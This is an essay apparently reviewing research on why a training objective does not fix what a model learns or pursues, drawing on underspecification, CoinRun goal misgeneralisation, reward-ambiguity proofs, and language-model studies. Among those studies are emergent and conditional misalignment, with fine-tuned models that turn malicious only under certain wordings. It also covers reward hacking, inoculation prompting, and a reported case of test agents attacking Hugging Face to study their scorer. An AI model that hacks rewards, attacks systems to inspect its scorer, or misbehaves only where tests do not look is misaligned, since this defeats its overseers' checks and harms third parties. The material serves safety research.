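*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a follow-up which found that the copies relying on the shortcut and the copies using grammar lie in separate basins of the loss, so the differences between them are not just noise around a single solution. A basin is a region of weights with low loss, surrounded by higher loss. Gradient descent mostly moves downhill, so once a copy has settled in one basin, more training of the same kind is unlikely to move it to the other.

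D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which the training data itself favours the wrong function. For instance, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the marks helped to predict the diagnosis, we would expect every network trained on those images to use them. With underspecification, one training run may produce a network that works in a new setting while the next produces one that fails.

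D'Amour and colleagues' clearest example uses genetic predictors rather than a neural network. Doctors can estimate the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants, many of which fall into groups that nearly always occur together. The researchers built 1,000 predictors, each using a different selection of variants from these groups. All were about equally accurate for the mostly British population whose data they were built from. Their accuracy varied far more for people from other backgrounds, and a predictor's rank in the first population was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135). The researchers also found signs of underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

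### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network may predict its training data almost perfectly without having found the law behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this possibility using the motion of planets. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, to predict each planet's next position. The network accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in solar systems it hadn't seen.

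Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned something closer to Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on a planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They repeated the search with five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them sensible. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they did the same with a program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law each time.

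The extra training changed the network, so the experiment shows what the network tended to learn next rather than what it computed before. A search for formulas may also return nonsense because the predictions are inaccurate. Still, if the network had been calculating forces all along, we would expect it to have a head start in learning them. The experiment shows that it had none, even though it predicted orbits almost perfectly.

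Vafa and colleagues' results on the board game Othello suggest a reason. They took networks that could already predict legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction, so a network can predict moves well without distinguishing between them. Other researchers had read the board from an Othello network's internal activity with few errors. Both findings can be true because a network can carry information about the whole board without relying on all of it when it learns a new task.

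*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure with orbits to how Vafa and colleagues presented positions to the network. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. Neighbouring intervals began with unrelated random representations, so the network first had to learn which positions were near each other, and it learned this only roughly.

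Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary numerical coordinates and added some noise to the inputs in training, to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse off the network's internal activity almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. With only two positions, they could read the force more accurately than the dimensions of the ellipse. The loss function was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the architecture. The networks with more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the network with the lowest loss would have favored Kepler's approach, which uses the ellipse, over Newton's, which uses the force.

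A quantity can be readable from a network's activity without the network using it. A difference in internal quantities also belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, since two networks could use different quantities to compute the same function. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows mathematically that two models can have almost identical outputs and very different internal representations. But the two kinds of orbit predictor should also differ in their outputs outside the training distribution. If a passing star knocked a planet into a new orbit, a network that uses only the last two positions could soon follow the new path, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 would for some time be fitting it to positions from both orbits. Liu and colleagues expect differences of this general kind but haven't tested for them.

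### The same recipe with different random seeds

Today's language models learn from far more text than BERT did, which might reduce the effect of chance on what they learn. Researchers can measure that effect by changing only the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the starting weights and the order of the training texts.

*PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new training runs of small language models, which together with five older runs make ten at each of five sizes. It found that training went very similarly across seeds, apart from some outliers. This supports the defender, since it suggests that a training recipe usually produces much the same kind of model.

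Fehlauer and colleagues compared five runs of each size of these models, using the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities rather than their scores. Early in training, the runs became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. Between about the 256th and the 2,000th training step, they started to use the context and became much less alike, although their loss fell throughout. This is possible because two models can approach the truth from different sides. Suppose the true probability of "stove" is 75 per cent and both models start at 50. If one moves to 65 and the other to 85, both are more accurate than before, but they now disagree.

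After this, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended up about as different as they had been before training. The runs agreed best on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they were less alike at the end of training than at the beginning, when they all gave nearly equal probability to every word.

Two studies of "pre-pretraining" also found that some effects of training were stable across runs while others varied by chance. In pre-pretraining, developers briefly train a model on artificial strings, such as matching brackets, before giving it ordinary text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three seeds of a model with three billion weights. The extra stage raised the average score on a set of tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, but its effect on a test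 of choosing grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) used smaller models and several languages. It found that the same procedure often helped in one run and hurt in another, although one procedure helped every time.

These findings fit the mathematics of the loss, in which common contexts count far more than rare ones. The trend in Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggests that larger models may agree more across runs, and all the models in these studies are small by the standards of 2026, so two runs of a current commercial model may not differ as much as two of the BERT copies. But agreement on common words is weak evidence of agreement in unusual situations, which safety tests are most likely to miss.

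### The preference for simple functions

A network could compute any of countless functions that fit its training data, but trained networks generally do quite well on new examples. They must therefore have an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some of these functions rather than others. If this bias always led to the simplest function, the training objective and data together might still determine the learned function. The learned cash register would add, because adding is simpler than adding and also stopping at 100.

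There is good evidence for such a bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied small networks that take seven yes-or-no values and return a single yes or no. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. The other 64 outputs could be anything, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 18 billion billion, fit the training data perfectly. Choosing one of these functions at random would do no better than chance on the remaining inputs, but the networks did much better than chance when the correct function was simple.

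To find out why, the researchers randomly set the weights of untrained networks 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of its outputs. The probability of getting a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The number of functions rises exponentially with complexity, and the published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), reports that the bias toward simple functions exactly counteracts this growth.

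Mingard and colleagues then treat training as a case of Bayes' rule. For a function f and a training set S,

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f. If a function fits all the training data, P(S | f) is 1. For any two functions that fit, f₁ and f₂, this leaves

P(f₁ | S) / P(f₂ | S) = P(f₁) / P(f₂)

The training data eliminate the functions that don't fit them. Among the functions that do fit, how much more likely a network is to learn one than another depends entirely on their probabilities before training. This rule is only an approximation, because it assumes that weights are sampled at random and gradient descent doesn't sample them that way, but it predicted the results of actual training well.

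An experiment by the same researchers shows where the bias comes from. They increased the spread of the starting weights, which made complex functions more likely, and trained the networks on the same data until the networks made no errors on it. These networks did much worse on the remaining inputs when the correct function was simple. The researchers had changed only how they chose the starting weights, yet the networks learned different functions with the same objective, training data and final training error.

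The defender is right that inductive bias greatly narrows the choice of function. But the training objective doesn't contain information about this bias, which we get by studying architectures and starting weights. The bias also doesn't always narrow the choice to one function. Mingard and colleagues' networks learned many different functions when they started from different random weights, and the 100 copies of BERT learned different functions even though they had the same architecture and pretrained weights.

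Developers can write some of this preference into the objective by adding a penalty for large weights. In the small network for the cash register, such a penalty would push w towards 0 and produce a register that adds. The penalty favours addition because adding needs one weight fewer than stopping at 100 in this network, not because addition bills customers fairly.

A preference for simplicity also helps only to the extent that it fits the task. Mingard and colleagues note that, averaged over all possible target functions, a learner with a strong preference for simple ones does no better than a learner with none. Suppose that the engineer's bills came from a bus company instead of a shop, that each lists the fares for two journeys, and that the company never charges a passenger more than 100 a day. The training data would contain the same numbers, so the loss would also be the same. The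 network would probably still learn to add, and it would overcharge passengers whose fares for the day came to more than 100.

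## Experiments in which the same training signal produced different goals

A cash register that stops at 100 has learned an unintended function, but it has no goals. To test whether one objective can also produce different goals, researchers need a system that acts and a situation in which the rewarded goal and a rival goal would lead to different actions. The first experiments used simple video games. Later experiments trained language models with the same loss or reward but changed the wording of the training prompts.

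### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A computer generated the levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

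The researchers then put the coin in random places within the character's reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The distinction is useful because we can't learn much about an agent's goal from levels it can't play.

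An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, which means it may not have ignored the coin completely. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment, in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, we might have taken 59 per cent as evidence that the agent usually pursues coins.

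The agent runs to the end of the level, but its goal could be either to reach the wall or to move right. Langosco and colleagues therefore tested it in levels where the character could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, which fits a goal of moving right.

The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. So a single training run with a single reward produced an actor that tended to move right and a critic that valued reaching the wall, and neither tracked the coin.

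The agent's goal changed when the researchers changed the training levels. When they placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of those levels, the agent became much more likely to go to the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere. Every version rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, so an engineer who read only the reward function would have ascribed the same goal to agents that collect coins and agents that run past them.

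The learning method can matter too. *CoinRun* describes a second agent that learned from the original levels and then kept learning in the new ones without any reward information. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so it is hard to call either choice wrong.

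In another game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. In training, collecting keys had been a means to the rewarded task, whereas the position of the coin had been a perfect substitute for it. The agent kept collecting keys after doing so stopped helping.

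These agents were small networks in simple games, and the researchers inferred their goals from behaviour alone. They accept that other goals might explain the same behaviour. They also proposed a formal test of whether a sequence of moves is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule, but they could calculate it only in a very simple grid. CoinRun is still good evidence about goals, because the agent found its way through many different levels to reach the same end.

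### How rare the revealing levels can be

In CoinRun's training levels, the agent never lost reward by running right. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent sometimes loses reward by pursuing the wrong goal. They call the levels where this happens distinguishing levels.

Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 on each level, 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still get the best possible score on the other 99 per cent, so even if it scores zero on every distinguishing level, its average is at most 0.01 below the best. Training could therefore end with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with the wrong goal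 can count as successfully trained if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the permitted shortfall in average score.

The proof shows only that this could happen, so they tested whether it does by training a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of the training levels. They found a similar threshold in a game with keys and chests. In a third game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the mouse could learn to look for the dish instead. Placing the cheese away from the dish in about 1 per cent of levels was enough to prevent this. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore can't be assumed to be enough for other tasks.

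The remedy proposed by Abdel Sadek and colleagues offers some support to people who want to infer a model's goals from its training objective. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. Part of the training program, called the adversary, searches for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will tend to choose levels where the cheese is far from the corner. The researchers prove that an agent that comes close enough to minimising its worst regret must also score nearly as high as possible on any mixture of the available levels, so pursuing a wrong goal can't greatly lower its score on the right one.

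This guarantee shows that some objectives constrain an agent's behaviour much more than others do. But it requires the right reward in unusual situations, training levels that include those situations, and training that gets close to the optimum. Existing methods don't always get that close. They usually did better than ordinary training, but in the game with keys and chests one of them did worse, because it estimated the best possible scores badly. The strongest version, which calculated those scores exactly, worked even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Someone who knew only that developers had used this kind of objective couldn't tell which of these results they got.

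### The same insecure code, requested for different reasons

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and repeats parts of it. In the training examples, users asked for help with programming and the assistant replied with code containing security flaws that nobody had asked for and that it didn't mention. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

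The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team found 20 per cent of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Another language model graded the answers, and it counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent, so that nonsense wouldn't inflate the rate.

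The most important control kept the same insecure code in the assistant's replies but changed the users' requests so that they asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. Models trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned on the standard questions, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the requests mattered because an assistant can give insecure code to a teacher without being malicious. Training had lowered the same kind of loss on the same replies, but it affected behavior in other conversations differently.

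Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it clearly in GPT-4o, whose rate of deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. The paper also tested 12 models with publicly available weights, training each twice with different random seeds. Only two, both very large, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. Nadaf trained a model with 14 billion weights and found no sign of the expected contrast in its answers. Versions trained on the unexplained insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for versions trained on the educational examples.

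These results weaken any claim that training on insecure code reliably makes language models misaligned. But they don't support inferring a model's goal from its loss function, because the models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* received the same kind of training and still responded differently. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more.

Nadaf offers one explanation of why the starting model matters. He had the 14-billion-weight model read the same answers twice, telling it first that the speaker was reckless and then that the speaker was cautious. He used the differences in the model's internal activity to find a small set of directions that seemed to represent the speaker's character, or persona. When he blocked these directions during a later round of harmful training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking random directions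 had no effect. On this account, the training data strengthens a persona the model could already represent, and one can't tell from the loss which personas those are. The explanation needs more testing, because Nadaf worked alone and studied a single model, and blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

The educational control also produced some misalignment that the standard questions did not detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational examples and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to those questions. But when they reworded the questions to look like requests for teaching materials, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording.

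They call this conditional misalignment, and it also appeared when they mixed bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o trained on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When told to format its answers like code, it gave misaligned answers 25.0 per cent of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A developer who tested these models with only the standard questions would have passed them all.

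These tests score what a model says, which is weaker evidence about its goals than watching an agent run past a coin, because a model that praises a dictator in one reply hasn't acted to bring about any outcome. The results show that the models learned different functions, and they make it plausible that the models would also pursue different things if they could act.

### Training prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour

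If the stated reason for a request can change what a model learns, developers might be able to use this effect to shape training. Two groups proposed the same method, inoculation prompting, in October 2025. The developer edits the training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour, leaves the replies unchanged, and removes the added instruction when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. They trained another version on the same answers, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each question. Without the instruction, this version answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without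 the capitals.

Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the replies less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. The mathematics of the loss shows how this could happen. A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct token, cross-entropy loss pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The instruction then reduces the push to about a tenth of its size, from 0.99 to 0.1.

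This explanation predicts that an instruction will help only if the model takes it to imply the unwanted behaviour, and the experimental results mostly fit this. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with the instruction "You are Bob", which worked about as well as asking for Spanish. The equivalent instruction for Alice, a character they had taught the model to associate with capitals, had a weaker effect, and they couldn't explain why. Nobody could predict either result from the loss alone, because both depend on what the model had learned earlier.

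The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was put in front of the insecure-code training examples, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but it still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. The same sentence worked for two other kinds of training data, one of which contained only eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. An irrelevant instruction didn't help, and neither did one that said only that the model writes code for users. The model therefore learned to write insecure code with or without the sentence in its training prompts, but the sentence affected how often it gave misaligned answers to other questions.

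Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used instructions that asked for the narrow behaviour itself. In one of their four experiments, every training example was a program that passed the test it was given without solving the problem. A model trained on these programs with an instruction asking for them later produced fewer such programs, and more correct solutions, than a model trained on them without the instruction. The other experiments concerned flattery, rude replies and misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

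The method is sensitive to small changes in wording. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it praised a user's correct answer to a mathematics problem, which tends to make a model agree with wrong answers too. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. We could not predict this difference from the loss function alone.

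The models in both papers were trained to reproduce replies someone else had chosen. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested an inoculating instruction in a setting built to study reward hacking under reinforcement learning. Two models exploited a loophole almost 100 per cent of the time with the instruction and almost never without it. The paper concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and that the models hadn't deeply internalised it.

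In a 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tried the method in the kind of training Anthropic uses for models it releases. Dubiński and colleagues report that prompts presenting reward hacking as acceptable substantially reduced emergent misalignment in this study. This is the most realistic of the experiments, so the effect is less likely to be limited to small models and artificial data. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a model could still be misaligned in particular contexts after further training on human preferences.

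Dubiński and colleagues found a similar weakness in inoculation prompting. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These instructions made it give misaligned answers, but had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In a different experiment, training GPT-4.1 on its own replies, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Inoculation therefore seems to change both when and how much a model misbehaves.

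### Whether the signal was really the same

Strictly speaking, these language models did not receive the same training signal, because changing the prompts changes the training data. The expected loss R(θ) is an average over the training texts, so different prompts give a different R(θ), even if the formula inside the average is still −log f_θ(y | x). Similarly, the training signal differs between versions of CoinRun with differently placed coins, because the agents' average reward depends on the levels they play.

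People who infer a model's goal from its training objective use only the formula or the reward function. "It predicts the next token" is true both of a model trained on code for a security class and of one trained on the same code without an explanation, and "it gets a reward for reaching the coin" is true of all the CoinRun agents. If this information were enough to identify a goal, changing the prompts or the levels would not have changed the goals.

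The critic could include the training data in the objective. The inference would then be more accurate but no longer simple, because the critic would have to predict how a particular model will interpret thousands of examples. Betley and colleagues could reasonably guess after their experiments that a teacher's request gives the model an explanation other than malice. It would have been hard to predict before the experiments that a preference for out-of-tune recorders would make a model malicious, or that an instruction to seek the truth would undo an inoculation.

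Even the training data and the loss together don't determine how a model will behave. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same examples, with the same prompts and settings, changing only the random seed. The examples included 90 answers that fitted the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with an inoculating instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. The researchers then instructed the models to be funny when role-playing and asked for their names. Some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90 per cent of the time. This test measured the models' names rather than their goals, but a model's persona affects how it behaves. The critic can't attribute the difference to the loss or the examples, which were the same for every copy. It must come from chance, as with the copies of BERT that learned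 different ways of comparing sentences.

The original CoinRun result also avoids the critic's objection, because it doesn't rely on comparing two training sets. One agent trained on one set of levels, where running right always led to the coin. The agent did learn what training rewarded, but the reward fitted at least two goals, getting the coin and running right. From the reward function alone, we would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to get the coin.

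### Motives that fit the same training

In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to work out which motives a course of training could produce. It treats a motive as a pattern in the network's processing that leads to certain actions. During training, an action might pass a test, for example, which leads to a reward and then to a change in the weights that strengthens or weakens the pattern. The model predicts that the patterns driving a system after its release will tend to be those whose actions led training to preserve them.

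In CoinRun, moving right led to the coin, which led to the reward, which strengthened whatever in the agent had chosen that move. An agent could make the same moves while aiming at any step in this sequence, so training would preserve a desire to go right as readily as a desire for coins or for reward. Influence after release is a later step in the same kind of sequence, so a model could aim for that too.

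The theory also helps explain inoculation. If a training prompt doesn't ask for reward hacking, a model that only does what users ask won't reliably hack, so training favours some other motive. If the prompt does ask for it, obedience also earns reward, and an obedient model has no reason to hack when nobody asks. But the other motive still earns reward when the prompt asks for hacking, and the theory doesn't predict which of the two the model will acquire. That seems to depend on what the model was like before this training and on the prompt's exact wording.

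*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out important causes. The model ignores the effects of a system reflecting on its own motives, which the paper says might matter most. The paper also predicts that motives will change after release as systems acquire better memories and communicate more with one another. The model is therefore most useful for listing candidate motives, and researchers need other evidence to choose between them.

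Sometimes that evidence does suggest that a system cares about its score. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". This counts against the view that reward training never makes a system care about how it is scored. But an agent that only wanted to complete its assigned task, or appear to have completed it, would also have reason to study the scorer.

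The difference would matter in later, more capable systems. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a capable system which consistently wanted reward would look for new ways to get it, whereas one with a mixture of narrower motives probably wouldn't.

A model's goal may match its training objective, and some of the CoinRun agents did learn to go for the coin. But the agents that learned this and the agents that didn't had the same reward function, and the researchers could tell them apart only by moving the coin. Researchers likewise have to test any other model to establish that its goal matches its objective, using situations where that objective and other possible goals would lead to different actions.

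## Why the learned function does not determine the goal

Even if researchers knew what a trained system would do in every possible situation, and so knew its learned function exactly, they would still have to work out which outcomes, if any, it pursues as goals. The function specifies only the output for each input, and the same outputs can usually serve more than one outcome.

### The goal of a computation and the goal of a system

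The goal of the cash register's computation is a fair bill, but the register doesn't adjust its behavior to produce one. If the shopkeeper enters a wrong price, the register adds that price, and nothing it does depends on whether the customer pays the right amount. We can know what it computes and why without finding any outcome that it pursues.

A thermostat seems closer to having a goal. Its function outputs "on" below 20 degrees and "off" above, and the goal of this computation is a steady room temperature. If someone opens a window, the thermostat keeps the heater on for longer and the room stays near 20 degrees. But if the same thermostat is connected to an air conditioner, it makes a cold room colder. A system with the goal of a warm room would change its output once "on" had started to cool the room, and the thermostat doesn't. It computes the same function with either machine, so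 we can't tell whether the room will stay at 20 degrees without also looking at the wiring.

A chess program steers towards an outcome, but its moves leave some doubt about what that outcome is. Many chess programs look a few moves ahead and choose the line that leads to the position with the highest score, using a formula that counts pieces and other advantages. Suppose such a program throws away a certain win to capture a pawn. Even with a complete list of its moves, we couldn't tell whether its goal is to win and it made a mistake, or its goal is a high score and it made none.

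A language model's function turns text into probabilities, and the effects of those probabilities depend on other software, much as the thermostat's effects depend on the wiring. A phone keyboard might use the probabilities to suggest the next word, while another program might run any command the model writes. The same line of text could do nothing on the keyboard but delete a file when the other program runs it. In a related distinction, Goldstein and Levinstein say that questions about representation are mainly about the language model, whereas questions about dispositions to act are mainly about the chatbot that developers build by sampling from it.

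Some philosophers accept interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that the view doesn't require a system to be conscious or intelligent, or to contain a particular internal state for each desire. An interpretationist can easily deny that the cash register has a goal, because saying that it wants the right total explains nothing more than saying that it adds. But several goals may explain a more complicated system's behaviour equally well, a problem that researchers in reinforcement learning have studied mathematically.

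### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. This reward is a hypothetical score that the agent acts as if it were maximising, and it may differ from the agent's training reward. The behaviour is a policy, the learned function that gives the agent's action in every state.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal in a known environment. A reward fits the policy π if no other action is ever better than the one the agent takes:

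Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Many rewards meet this condition. If two rewards fit, their sum does too. A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, because all actions are then equally good. Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy. They proposed rules of thumb for choosing among the rewards, such as preferring one that makes the observed policy beat its rivals by as much as possible. Such a rule selects a reward without giving us evidence that the agent pursues it.

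We can reasonably dismiss the reward of zero, since an agent with no preferences would have no reason to behave consistently. Other rewards are harder to dismiss. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a general way to produce them, called potential shaping. Choose any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state and gives zero to states where the task ends. Then replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

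R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent receives the potential of each state it enters, discounted by one step, and pays it back on leaving. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe this change as widely known to preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

One example is a corridor with three places, called start, middle and end. The agent can move one place or stay where it is, the task finishes at the end, and γ is 0.9. Reward A gives 1 for reaching the end and nothing otherwise. Reward B is A shaped with a potential of 5 in the middle and zero elsewhere.

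| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 4.5 |
| Middle to end | 1 | −4 |
| Staying at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Staying in the middle | 0 | −0.5 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | −5 |

For example, the step from start to middle earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the step from middle to end earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4. An agent that walks straight to the end gets the same total from either reward:

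- Reward A: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- Reward B: 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9

With reward B, the agent walks to the end, just as it would with reward A, even though B looks like a liking for the middle and a dislike of the end. Once the agent is in the middle, all its options give negative reward, and going to the end is the least bad. Going to the end gives −4, while staying in the middle for ever gives −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5. Going back to the start also gives −5, and the agent can recover only 81% of that loss by returning to the middle.

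A and B are different goals, even though their optimal policies are the same in every arrangement of corridors as long as γ stays at 0.9. Under that condition, the choice between them does not affect our predictions. But suppose that further training makes the agent less patient, so that γ falls to 0.5, while its rewards stay as they are in the table. With reward A, it still walks to the end. With reward B, it stops in the middle, because the total discounted penalty for staying there for ever is now only 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1, compared with 4 for going to the end. The two rewards therefore lead to different behaviour after a change in the agent that we could not have foreseen from the original policy.

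Watching an agent learn may not reveal its goal either. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with higher estimates of how good some states are. In the corridor, the first learner would be rewarded for reaching the middle, and the second would start by estimating the middle's value at 5. Wiewiora proves that two such learners make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable. An observer therefore couldn't tell whether an agent went to the middle because it valued being there or because it overestimated the reward it would get from there.

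### What we can do with an ambiguous reward

Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. Someone who wants to build a robot that walks the corridor as well as the original agent can use either reward A or reward B. In general, if the environment stays fixed, many kinds of data are enough to work out an optimal policy, including demonstrations by an optimal agent or by agents that make mistakes in certain known ways.

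One exception is a set of comparisons without any mistakes. If a judge always prefers outcome X to Y and Y to Z, we learn the order, but not whether Y is better than an even chance of X or Z. An agent may need to know this if its actions have uncertain results. A less reliable judge can give us more information. A common model assumes that judges make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value. If a judge who fits this model picks X over Y 73 per cent of the time and Y over Z 95 per cent of the time, X is worth about 1 unit more than Y, and Y about 3 units more than Z, so Y is better than the gamble. This works only if the judge's mistakes follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that we could not infer the sizes of the gaps from many other kinds of mistake.

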